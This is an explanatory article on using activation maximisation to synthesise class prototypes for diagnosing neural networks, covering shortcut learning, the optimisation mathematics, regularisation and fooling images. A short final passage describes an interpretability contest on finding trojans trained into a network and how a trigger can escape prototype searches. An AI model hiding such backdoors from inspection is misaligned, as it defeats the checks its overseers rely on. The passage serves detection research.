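# Diagnosing Neural Networks with Synthesised Prototypes

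## What a synthesised prototype is, and what it means to diagnose a network

A synthesised prototype is an input computed to get the highest possible score for one answer from a trained neural network. For example, to make a prototype of "banana" from a network that sorts photographs, a researcher starts with a picture of random noise and changes it step by step until the network gives it a very high banana score. A person then judges whether the picture shows what a banana picture should. Computer-vision researchers developed the technique, and analysts in other fields have since used it to check whether a network has learned sensible things, without working out everything that happens inside it.

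Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, computed such pictures for a range of everyday objects to check what a network had learned. Engineers train a network on many examples and hope that it learns the essentials, such as that a fork has a handle and two to four tines, while its colour and orientation do not matter. The pictures for "dumbbell" revealed a fault, because all four that were published show part of a muscular arm as well as dumbbells. The researchers guessed that the training photographs had perhaps never included a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

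Ordinary testing may not reveal such a fault. If nearly every photograph of a dumbbell includes a weightlifter, a network that relies partly on the arm will still do well on new photographs from the same source. It may do worse on a dumbbell on a shop shelf, or label a bare arm as a dumbbell, but Mordvintsev and colleagues did not report testing either.

### Scores, gradients and test accuracy

Once trained, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the duration and cost of a trip, and produces other numbers. It does this through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the total on. During training, an algorithm goes through examples with known answers and adjusts the weights to make the errors smaller. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, has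 more than 60 million of these adjustable numbers, so nobody can learn much by reading them one at a time.

A classifier's output is one raw number per class, the class score (or logit). A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs gives a photograph a cat score of 2 and a dog score of 0. The probability of "cat" is then about 0.88. Scores of 12 and 10 give the same probability. A high probability for "cat" therefore means only that the cat score is well above the dog score, and the cat score itself may be high or low.

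The gradient of a score is a list with one entry for each number in the input. Each entry gives the rate at which the score would change if that number alone changed very slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the cat score by 0.03, the entry for that pixel is 3. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, with one entry for each weight. To make a prototype, a program holds the weights fixed and changes the input a little at a time in the direction that raises the score. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named this procedure activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009).

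Test accuracy, the standard measure of a classifier, is the share of correct answers on examples that the developers kept out of training. It can miss a classifier's reliance on accidental patterns in the data. Developers usually make the test set by splitting one collection at random, as Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, so an accidental pattern that runs through the collection appears in both parts. The makers of the PASCAL VOC image collection, for example, gathered its photographs automatically from Flickr, and many of the horse pictures carried a copyright mark. A classifier learned to recognise horses by the mark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and entrants of the competition built on these pictures overlooked the marks for many years.

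Researchers call such a system a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Pfungst explained the feat in 1911. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse had been reading the questioner's posture. A commission of experts had watched Hans answer correctly without noticing this. Some modern cases could do harm. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) cite a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital, which correlated with how common the disease was there.

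Test accuracy can be misleading. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) compares two classifiers trained to separate online newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. Both were support vector machines, an older technique than deep networks. One learned from the original posts, and the other from a version without many of the features that would not carry over to other texts. The first scored 94.0% on the usual test set and the second 88.6%. On web pages about the same two subjects, 819 for each, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages. Part of the problem was the word "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

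*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why training tends to settle on such shortcuts. A shortcut that fits most of the examples soon brings the error on them close to zero, which leaves little gradient to push the weights towards the features that matter.

### Three things called prototypes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) describe the word "prototype" as "overloaded" in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs could have a prototype of a cat in at least three senses.

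A synthesised prototype (a prototype, for short) of a cat is a new picture of a cat, computed from the network. Alwosheel, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2019), in *‘Computer says no’ is not enough*, stress that this means drawing a cat rather than selecting one from the training data. An analyst would expect the drawing to have whiskers, and a drawing of a dog to have features that distinguish dogs.

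A selected example is a real photograph of a cat or a dog picked from the dataset, perhaps because it gets the highest score. Erhan and colleagues considered this option first and saw two difficulties. It is unclear how many photographs to keep, and it is hard to tell by inspection what they have in common or which part of each one produced the high score. The phrase "prototypical examples" can refer to either selected or synthesised examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses it for items from the dataset, which it contrasts with pictures made by activation maximisation, while Alwosheel and colleagues use it for synthesised examples.

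A learned prototype is part of the network. In Li and colleagues' design, the network stores reference cases during training and classifies a new input by its distance from each. A network built this way to tell cats from dogs would store a few typical cats and dogs, and label a new animal by how closely it resembled them.

Whether a picture is computed or selected affects what an analyst can conclude from it. A photograph of a cat on a sofa contains the sofa whether or not the sofa affected the score. In a prototype, a sofa would be there because adding it raised the score, or because of a constraint the researcher imposed to make the picture look natural. An arm in a computed picture of a dumbbell is therefore better evidence about the network than an arm in a photograph. But Li and colleagues object that a prototype computed under such constraints mixes what the network computes with something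 from outside it.

### Diagnosis and its neighbours

Erhan and colleagues first applied the technique in 2009, to the internal units of networks trained without class labels on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to the class scores of a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017; journal version 2018), a tutorial, presented the result as a prototype of a class and discussed its use in validating models. Other fields were slower to adopt the technique. *A trans-disciplinary review of deep learning research for water resources scientists* (2017) called the approach "quite alien to hydrology". In 2019 Alwosheel and colleagues brought it to choice modelling, the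 study of how people choose between options such as driving and taking the bus.

Choice modellers have traditionally used discrete choice models, which predict the option a person will pick from weighted attributes such as time and cost. An analyst can read the weights and check whether they make sense. A neural network often predicts better but has no such weights to read. Alwosheel and colleagues proposed to diagnose the network, by which they mean testing how far it has learned intuitive and desirable relations, and hence how far an analyst can trust it. They state that they do not aim to interpret the network fully. A network learns many more relations than a handful of prototypes can show, and even after a successful diagnosis they would use it for forecasting and leave behavioural and economic analysis to other models.

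"Intuitive" and "desirable" are separate requirements. A network that predicted more car trips as driving became slower would probably fail the first. As an example of failing the second, Alwosheel and colleagues give a recruitment network that favoured male candidates. It had reproduced a bias in its training data, so it would have scored well on a test set with the same bias. Both requirements also depend on who is judging. Alwosheel and colleagues remark that some analysts would expect and accept the weightlifter's arm in the dumbbell pictures, whereas others would not. The prototype shows the relation, and the analyst has to decide whether it is a fault. They acknowledge that this makes the process subjective and call for more objective guidelines.

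Diagnosis by prototype is a post-hoc method, one that people apply to a trained network without changing it. Montavon and colleagues say such methods aim for a functional understanding, which characterises what a network does with its inputs without explaining its inner workings. Many post-hoc methods explain a single prediction. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a saliency map, for example, marks the pixels of one photograph where a small change would most change the prediction. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many altered copies of one input with parts missing, records the model's output for each, and fits a short list of weighted features to the results. For a diagnosis of flu, the list might show that sneezing and headache count in favour and the absence of fatigue counts against.

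Explanations of this kind start from a particular input, so they can reveal only how the network handles that input. A map of one horse photograph can show that a classifier relies on the copyright mark, but only if the photograph has the mark on it. A prototype is synthesised for a whole class, so nobody has to find a revealing photograph first, but it doesn't explain why the network gave a particular patient or picture its label.

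Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes an inherently interpretable model as one whose designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether a person will be arrested again from three rules about age and past crimes. A reader can follow the rules to the answer, and the explanation is faithful because the rules are the model. Discrete choice models are also inherently interpretable. Rudin allows for a spectrum, from fully transparent models to ones with only light constraints. Lipton warns that the type of model guarantees little, since a very deep decision tree or a linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to understand than a small neural network.

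### Trust that is felt and trust that is warranted

Diagnosing a network can help someone decide how far to trust it, and Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model. A doctor who acts on a computer's diagnosis of one patient is trusting a prediction, while a hospital that puts the system into use is trusting the model to behave reasonably on cases nobody has seen yet. Prototypes bear mainly on the hospital's decision, because they represent a class rather than a particular patient, and a network with excellent prototypes can still get an individual case wrong.

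Trust can also be just a feeling. Lipton observes that people may be more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) gives a stricter account. It defines trust as an attitude of the user, and trustworthiness as the model's ability to keep a stated "contract", such as predicting correctly or not discriminating by race. Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the user's trust would change if someone altered the model's ability to keep the contract. If a user trusts a system because its screens look polished, making its predictions worse would not change that trust, so the trust is unwarranted, even if the system happens to be good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023)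 likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

Distrust can be warranted in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world. After seeing which parts of each picture had driven the prediction, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment included no good classifier, so the explanations might merely have made the students suspicious in general. A second experiment, with the newsgroup classifiers, makes this less likely, because participants had to choose between a better model and a worse one,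 and the explanations generally led them to the better one.

Those experiments used explanations of single predictions, but Jacovi and Miller's test also applies to prototypes. A convincing prototype is a reason to trust a network only if a worse network would have produced a less convincing one. Montavon and colleagues point out that if the constraint that keeps the picture realistic is too strong, it can hide the network's faults. A realistic picture of a dumbbell without an arm would then be evidence about the constraint rather than about the network.

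## How a prototype is computed from a trained network

To tell which features of a prototype come from the network and which from the settings of the search, an analyst has to know how activation maximisation works. Suppose a network predicts whether a traveller will go by car or by train. A prototype of "car" takes seven steps:

1. The analyst chooses the output to raise, here the probability of "car".
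2. The program makes up a starting trip, with a value for each attribute, such as how long each option takes and what it costs.
3. It runs the trip forward through the network to get the current probability of "car".
4. It works backwards through the layers to get the gradient of that probability.
5. It multiplies the gradient by a small number, the step size, and adds the result to the trip.
6. If an attribute has left the allowed range, the program moves it back to the nearest limit. This is clipping.
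7. It repeats steps 3 to 6 until the probability hardly rises any more, passes a threshold, or the program has made a set number of steps.

The resulting trip is the prototype. Alwosheel and colleagues give pseudocode for a version of this procedure. The core of the procedure has changed little since Erhan and colleagues described it, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still names the same two settings for the analyst to choose, the step size and the stopping rule.

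Training works the same way, except that it changes the weights and keeps the examples fixed. For choice data, training reduces an error equal to the sum of $-\ln P$ over all trips, where $P$ is the probability that the network gave to the option the traveller took. Alwosheel and colleagues' network for trips in London has 173 adjustable numbers, which they fitted to tens of thousands of trips. A prototype from it has 13 numbers, one per attribute, and the search uses real trips only to set the starting values and the allowed ranges. CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, so a prototype from it has about 155,000 numbers.

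### The objective and its gradient

Alwosheel and colleagues maximise the probability of an option minus a penalty on large input values. The usual penalty is the squared length of the input, $\|x\|^2$, which is the sum of the squares of all its values. The search then looks for the input $x$ that achieves

$$\max_x \; P_i(x) - \lambda \|x\|^2$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of option $i$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much probability the search will give up to keep the input values small.

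To climb, the program needs the gradient of $P_i$. Choice modellers call the score of an option its utility, $V$, and in their standard model the probabilities come from the utilities by the softmax formula, as they do in a classifier. Taking the logarithm of that formula gives $\ln P_i = V_i - \ln \sum_j e^{V_j}$. Differentiating both sides and multiplying by $P_i$ gives

$$\nabla P_i = P_i\Big(\nabla V_i - \sum_j P_j \nabla V_j\Big)$$

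where $\nabla$ stands for the gradient with respect to the input. The bracket compares the effect of a change on option $i$ with its average effect on all the options, weighted by their probabilities. A change that improves every option equally leaves the probability where it was. A slower train raises the probability of "car" even though nothing about the car has changed. The penalty adds a second term, $-2\lambda x$, which pulls every input value towards zero.

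With only two options the formula becomes $P(1-P)(\nabla V_{car} - \nabla V_{train})$, where $P$ is the probability of "car".

### A worked example

Take a model so simple that anyone can read what it has learned, and see whether the prototype recovers it. There are five inputs: car time, train time, car cost, train cost and the traveller's age. Each runs from −1, the lowest value in the data, to 1, the highest. The utility of each option falls by 2 for every unit of its own time and by 0.5 for every unit of its own cost, and age has no effect. The probability of "car" is then

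$$P(\text{car}) = \sigma(a \cdot x), \qquad a = (-2,\; 2,\; -0.5,\; 0.5,\; 0)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is softmax for two options. The product $a \cdot x$ multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. Time matters four times as much as cost.

At the top of the hill the two parts of the gradient cancel, so $P(1-P)\,a = 2\lambda x$, and therefore

$$x = \frac{P(1-P)}{2\lambda}\, a$$

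The prototype is proportional to the weights. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it is about (−0.62, 0.62, −0.16, 0.16, 0), and $P$ is about 0.93. An analyst could correctly infer from these numbers alone that the model favours the car when the car is quick and the train slow, that cost matters about a quarter as much as travel time, and that age does not matter. Erhan and colleagues noted the same relation for the first layer of a network, where the input of a given length that most activates a unit is proportional to the unit's weights.

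Without the penalty, only clipping limits the inputs, so every input that has any effect eventually reaches its limit. The prototype tends to (−1, 1, −1, 1, starting age) and $P$ tends to 0.993. Cost looks as decisive as time, although its weight is only a quarter as large. Age has no effect, so it keeps its starting value.

Here are the prototypes for five sizes of penalty, all with clipping:

| $\lambda$ | Car time | Train time | Car cost | Train cost | Age | $P$(car) |
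|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 1 | −0.21 | 0.21 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | −0.62 | 0.62 | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | −1 | 1 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | starting value | 0.993 |

At $\lambda = 10$ the prototype barely differs from an average-looking trip, and at 0.01 clipping already distorts the comparison between time and cost. Alwosheel and colleagues found a similar pattern with a real network. Too small a $\lambda$ could give extreme attribute values, and too large a $\lambda$ gave only noise, presumably because the penalty outweighed the network's output. They tried many values and kept the one whose prototypes seemed most meaningful to them. This is practical, but an analyst who picks the penalty by how sensible the prototypes look may remove the evidence of a fault.

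### Saturation

The factor $P(1-P)$ in the gradient is largest, at 0.25, when the two options are equally likely. At $P = 0.993$ it is about 0.007, so the same step size moves the inputs only a thirty-sixth as far. This flattening of the probability curve is called saturation. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a chapter of a manual for travel modellers, describes the curve as S-shaped, so a small improvement to an option can change which option is chosen when its probability is near one half, but has little effect when the option is very likely or very unlikely to be chosen.

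Saturation affects some attributes more than others. In the worked example, every input starts at 0, with no penalty and a step size of 1. The first step moves car time to −0.5 and car cost to −0.125, and raises $P$ from 0.5 to 0.89. By the eighth step, both times have reached their limits, but car cost has reached only −0.25. $P$ is then 0.986 and can barely rise further, so the costs change slowly and need about 160 more steps to reach their limits.

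The apparent importance of cost therefore depends on when the program stops. After 20 steps car cost is at −0.33, which looks like a moderate preference for a cheap car trip, and after 400 it is at −1. Published searches have used both step counts. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021), which made prototypes of brain-wave recordings, stopped at 400 because further steps made little difference to the output. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), a study of networks trained by trial and error, used 20, but it fixed the step length at 0.1, so its search did not slow down when the gradient shrank.

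A penalty also makes the result depend less on when the search stops. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a step size of 1, car time in the worked example reaches −0.62 by the fifth step and stays there, because the search has reached a maximum. Without the penalty, the objective would keep rising slowly.

Saturation can also slow the start of a search. For a trip with a slow, expensive car and a quick, cheap train, the probability of "car" is 0.007, and the first steps from there are tiny. Montavon and colleagues maximise the logarithm of the probability, which removes the factor $P_i$ from the gradient. In the two-option case this leaves $1-P$, which is close to 1 when the car is very unlikely, so the first steps are larger. The logarithm doesn't help when $P$ is close to 1, because $1-P$ is still small there.

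### Probability or class score

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score instead of the probability. They argued that a search can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others, and they wanted the search to concentrate on that class alone. They also tried maximising the probability, but the pictures were less distinct.

In the worked example, the gradient of the car's own utility is (−2, 0, −0.5, 0, 0), so a search on the class score produces a quick, cheap car trip and does not change the train's attributes. A search on the probability also makes the train slow and expensive. There is a good case for using the score with photographs, because making a picture less like a dog does not necessarily make it look like a cat. But travellers compare their options, and an analyst of travel data would want to know whether the network has learned that people are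 more likely to drive when the train is slow.

Another reason to maximise the probability rather than the score is that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so training on choices determines only the differences between utilities. In a discrete choice model, the analyst decides which attributes go into each utility. In an ordinary network, every input can affect every score, so two networks could make identical predictions with quite different class scores. One could have the car utility from the worked example. In the other, the car's score could be 0 for every trip, and the train's score could contain the whole difference between the two utilities. Activation maximisation on the car's score would then have no gradient to follow in the second network.

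Researchers who work with images mostly report that the class score gives better pictures, but they don't agree on why. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a widely used guide to the technique, gives Simonyan and colleagues' explanation as the standard one and suggests that the softmax function may also be harder to optimise through. If so, an equivalent formula that is easier to optimise should have helped, but in the experience the guide reports, it did not. It also says that the problem goes away when a strong image model keeps the search among realistic pictures.

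In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), however, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune point out that a picture with a high score for one class can score even higher for another. Maximising the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to produce a picture that also scores highly for "impala", another antelope. They recommend maximising the probability or its logarithm, which favours features that belong to only one class. Neither the score nor the probability guarantees a recognisable picture. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), direct ascent on the probability soon produced unrecognisable pictures with probabilities above 99.99%. An analyst who uses the class score can at least check afterwards that the intended class has the highest probability for the prototype.

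The choice of objective also changes the effect of $\lambda$. A penalty that works well for one objective may be useless for the other, because a probability cannot exceed 1 but a class score may be unbounded. If the search in the worked example used the class score with $\lambda = 0.1$, the best value for car time would be −10, far outside the allowed range. With $\lambda = 1$, it would be −1, and the best value for car cost would be −0.25.

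### Where zero is, and where the search begins

The penalty pulls inputs towards zero, so its effect depends on what zero represents. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from every picture, so an input of all zeros represented the average image. They started the search there and added the average back to the result. When an analyst scales attributes from −1 to 1, as Alwosheel and colleagues did, zero is the midpoint between the lowest and highest values, which may be far from typical. Driving times in their London data run from 0.03 to 2.06 hours, so zero represents about 63 minutes, while the average is about 17 minutes. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Montavon and colleagues avoid this problem by penalising the distance from the average example of the class.

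Under such a penalty, an attribute with no effect on the prediction ends up at zero, whatever its starting value. Ages in the London data run from 5 to 99, so if age had no effect, the prototypes would be travellers aged about 52. The higher ages in Alwosheel and colleagues' prototypes are between 50 and 53. The network might have learned something about age that led to these values, but the penalty alone could also have produced them. Searching without a penalty from several starting ages would help to distinguish these explanations. If the final ages were as scattered as the starting ones, age would probably have no effect on the prediction.

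*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* applies the penalty by multiplying the whole input by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.99, at every step. This is equivalent, because subtracting a multiple of $x$ from $x$ shrinks it by a constant proportion. Erhan and colleagues instead rescaled the input after each step to the average length of the real examples. They also tried keeping each pixel between 0 and 1, the range of the digit images, but got worse results. They did not think values outside that range mattered much, since they wanted to see the pattern a unit responds to, which need not be a possible image. Such values do matter for travel data, because a trip cannot have a negative duration.

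Clipping prevents negative durations, but it treats each attribute separately. A prototype could therefore combine the shortest drive in the London data, under two minutes, with the longest public transport journey, about 2.7 hours, though hardly any real trip would have both. Keeping the combination realistic requires stronger priors.

Starting points vary as much as penalties do. Erhan and colleagues gave every pixel a random value. Alwosheel and colleagues drew the starting attributes from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the real data, because purely random starts in earlier studies had often led to extreme and useless prototypes. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, began with a random image and first adjusted it until the network gave every class a roughly equal chance. They then maximised a class score, but this start would also suit maximising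 the class's probability, because it avoids the region where the class is very unlikely and the probability curve is flat.

### Local maxima and restarts

The search always moves uphill, so it can stop at a local maximum, a point higher than everything near it but lower than another peak. The starting point determines which peak it reaches. With a positive $\lambda$, the worked example has a single peak, and every start leads to it. A network with hidden layers may have many peaks. For example, it could give a high score for "grocery store" both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront seen from the car park, and a much lower score to a blend of the two.

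Analysts therefore run the search several times from different starts. Erhan and colleagues used nine random starts for each unit and were surprised to find that most led to roughly the same pattern, with similar final activations. They concluded that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the units tended to have one dominant peak. Later researchers also often got similar pictures from different random starts, according to the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues.

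If a few runs all reach the same peak, that is weaker evidence than it may seem that no other peak exists. In *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, Boender and Rinnooy Kan calculate how much restarts reveal about undiscovered peaks. They assume that the starts are spread evenly over the region and that, before any runs, every number of peaks is equally likely, as is every division of the region among them. If $n$ runs all reach the same peak, the probability that there is no other is $(n-2)/n$. For five runs, that probability is 60%, the expected number of peaks is two, and on average a tenth of the region leads to undiscovered peaks. The probability rises to 78% with nine runs and 95% with 40.

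Even these figures are too optimistic if the starts are not spread evenly. Alwosheel and colleagues' starts cluster around the average trip, so the search might never find a peak that it can reach only from very unusual trips, however many runs they made. Random-noise starts have the same weakness for images, because they all look much alike.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, ran the search from ten different starting images for each class. They grouped the roughly 1,300 training images of a class into ten clusters by how the network represented them internally, and made each starting image by averaging 15 images from the middle of a cluster. The search produced clearly different pictures for the same class. For "movie theater" they included rows of seats inside and the building's front by day and by night, and for "bell pepper" they included red,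 yellow and green peppers. These results show that a single prototype, or several similar ones, can miss much of what the network assigns to the class. They don't prove that each picture sits on a separate peak, because some of what it shows may be left over from the starting image.

*Feature Visualization* gives an example of the mistake this can cause. A prototype for one internal unit had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then computed several prototypes at once, with an extra term in the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new ones had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The unit responded mostly to the texture of fur, and it also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. However, rewarding differences can also add unrelated details to the pictures.

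The settings can also make different runs produce similar prototypes. A heavy penalty pulls every run towards the same point, and clipping can push every run into the same corner. In a second study, on Swiss travel data, Alwosheel and colleagues trained a network on only travel time and cost, and its five prototypes for each option were almost identical. They put this down to the network having less flexibility with so few attributes. The worked example suggests a simple reason, which is that every search moves towards the same corner if making an option quicker and cheaper always makes it more likely to be chosen.

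Different prototypes also do not prove that the objective has several peaks. On a saturated slope, runs from different starts may stop at different places on the same broad peak, and attributes with no effect may keep their different starting values. An analyst can check by evaluating the objective in small steps along the straight line between two prototypes. If it never dips, the two prototypes probably belong to the same peak.

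When there really are several peaks, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging the results, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all. Averaging is risky because the average of two peaks may itself have a low activation. Keeping only the highest gives a clean picture but discards the others, any of which might reveal a fault.

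## How prototypes are kept realistic

Without constraints, activation maximisation on an image network usually produces noise, and the network may still classify that noise with a probability close to 1. Researchers therefore add a prior, which is any constraint that steers the search towards realistic inputs.

### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* uses the term "fooling image" for a picture that no person would recognise but that a network labels with near certainty. The researchers made these images by following the gradient and also by using evolutionary algorithms, which change pictures at random and keep the changes that raise the network's probability for a label. On a network for handwritten digits, every evolutionary run took under 50 generations to produce static-like pictures that the network labelled as each digit with 99.99% probability.

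A version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations the median probability was only 22%, although 45 classes reached 99%. Pictures made of symmetrical, repeating patterns reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations. Some of these contained a few features of their class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white.

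The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures but did not get them. Their main explanation is that a classifier learns only to separate classes. It can tell a starfish from 999 other things by a few features that the others lack, without learning what a whole photograph of a starfish looks like. It also divides up the space of all possible pictures, most of which look like nothing, so a picture can lie deep inside the "starfish" region and still be far from any real photograph.

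The number of inputs makes this worse. Suppose each of the 155,000 numbers in an image has a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 in a class score. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that increases the score raises it by 155,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15.5. If the other scores stay the same, the odds in favour of the class are multiplied by more than five million, though a person would hardly see a difference in the image. Real networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes in roughly this way.

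Noise also comes from the way image networks are built. Many of their layers shrink the picture by sampling it at intervals or merging neighbouring values. *Feature Visualization* reports that working backwards through such a layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the search then adds to the picture, but it does not consider this a full explanation of the noise.

One could instead retrain the network with fooling images as an extra class. This failed for the digits. After 15 rounds of retraining, evolution still found new fooling images that the network classified with 99.99% probability. For ImageNet, one round cut the median probability for fooling images from 88% to 12%, perhaps because regular patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. But retraining produces a different network, so it doesn't help diagnose the original one.

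### Smoothness penalties and random transformations

The mildest priors use only the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. The program can subtract a penalty for differences between neighbours, or blur the picture slightly after every step.

Priors that suppress noise in prototypes also remove real detail. For example, a penalty on squared differences between adjacent pixels pushes the search to soften every edge. An edge that goes from black (0) to white (1) in a single step has a penalty of 1, but one that takes ten steps of 0.1 has a penalty of only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. A penalty on absolute differences would be 1 in both cases. Some researchers instead use a bilateral filter, which blurs a picture but preserves its strong edges. With any of these priors, an analyst who sees a dog with smeared fur can't be sure whether the network ignores individual hairs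 or the prior removed them.

Another mild prior is to shift, rotate or rescale the picture at random before each gradient calculation. The search then looks for a picture whose score is high on average over all these changes:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[S_c(\tau(x))\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a random transformation and $\mathbb{E}_{\tau}$ is the average over transformations. Averaging counters checkerboard noise because shifting a checkerboard by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, so a checkerboard that raises the score in one position tends to lower it in the next, whereas a dog's ear is still an ear after a small shift.

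At each step, *Feature Visualization* shifts the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Larger transformations suppress more noise, but the prototype then reveals less about the network. If the picture can be rotated by any angle, it has to score well upside down too, and the prototype can no longer show whether the network's response depends on the object being upright.

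### A Fourier representation

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that change slowly across the image to fine ones that alternate every pixel or two. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave a picture contains. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones.

*Feature Visualization* searches over the waves that make up the picture instead of its pixels, and scales them so that the broad ones change more easily. The amount of each wave in the picture is $wz$, where $w$ is a fixed weight and $z$ is the number the search adjusts. The gradient for $z$ is $w$ times the gradient for the wave's amount, and any change in $z$ is multiplied by $w$ again to give the change in that amount. In plain gradient ascent, the wave therefore changes $w^2$ times as fast as it would if the search adjusted its amount directly. If the gradients for their amounts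 are equal, a fine wave with a weight of 0.1 changes a hundred times more slowly than a broad one with a weight of 1.

The scaling changes only the path the search takes, and therefore which peak of the objective it reaches and how far it gets before stopping. Every picture is still possible, and the peaks stay in the same place. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the scaling counts as a prior or merely speeds up the search. Its pictures took 2,560 steps and would have kept improving slowly with many more, so they may lack fine noise partly because the search stopped when it did.

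The method also fails on many newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) tried it on a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another. Averaged over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the prototypes had far more fine detail than photographs, an excess the researchers had not seen with older networks. Adding more random transformations did not help.

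MACO treats an image as a sum of waves and fixes the strength of each wave at its average over ImageNet photographs. The search can change only the phases, which determine where the crests of each wave fall. Experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase, so changing only the phases can still produce recognisable images. MACO needs only two random changes at each step, a crop and some added noise. However, every prototype has the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the average photograph, so MACO would be poor at revealing that a network had learned to recognise a class by its unusually smooth pictures.

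### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow went back to searching the pixels directly, with mild priors only. Their method, Prototype Generation, works as follows for a network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels:

1. The program fills a colour image with random values between 0 and 1.
2. It adjusts the pixels until the network gives every class roughly the same probability.
3. It rescales a copy of the image by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, rotates it by up to 180 degrees, shifts it by up to half its width and height, and applies the network's usual preprocessing.
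4. It runs the copy through the network and calculates a loss, $L = -S_c + L_{hf}$. The first term is the class score with its sign reversed, and the second, the high-frequency loss, grows with the differences between adjacent pixels.
5. It works backwards to get the gradient of the loss for every pixel in the original image.
6. It changes the pixels to reduce the loss, using the optimiser Adam with a step size of 0.05.
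7. It repeats steps 3 to 6, for 512 steps in all.

Adam adjusts each pixel's step to the recent size of its gradient. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the pixel changes by about 0.05 per step, whatever the gradient's size, and can go from black to white in about 20 steps.

Tagade and Rumbelow avoid the Fourier representation because they found it made prototypes less representative of their classes. They judged this by path similarity, which measures how closely the units activated by a prototype match those activated by real images. However, the two methods they compared also used different transformations, so the Fourier representation may not have caused the difference. They had also chosen their transformations from 125 combinations by how well a goldfish prototype scored on path similarity.

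They later changed the method for a contest that Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Entrants had to find trojans, which are faults that the organisers had trained into a network. Suppose a class score gains 5 from an ordinary feature of the class and 1 from a trojan's trigger. A search for the highest score will fill the picture with the ordinary feature, and the analyst may never see the trigger.

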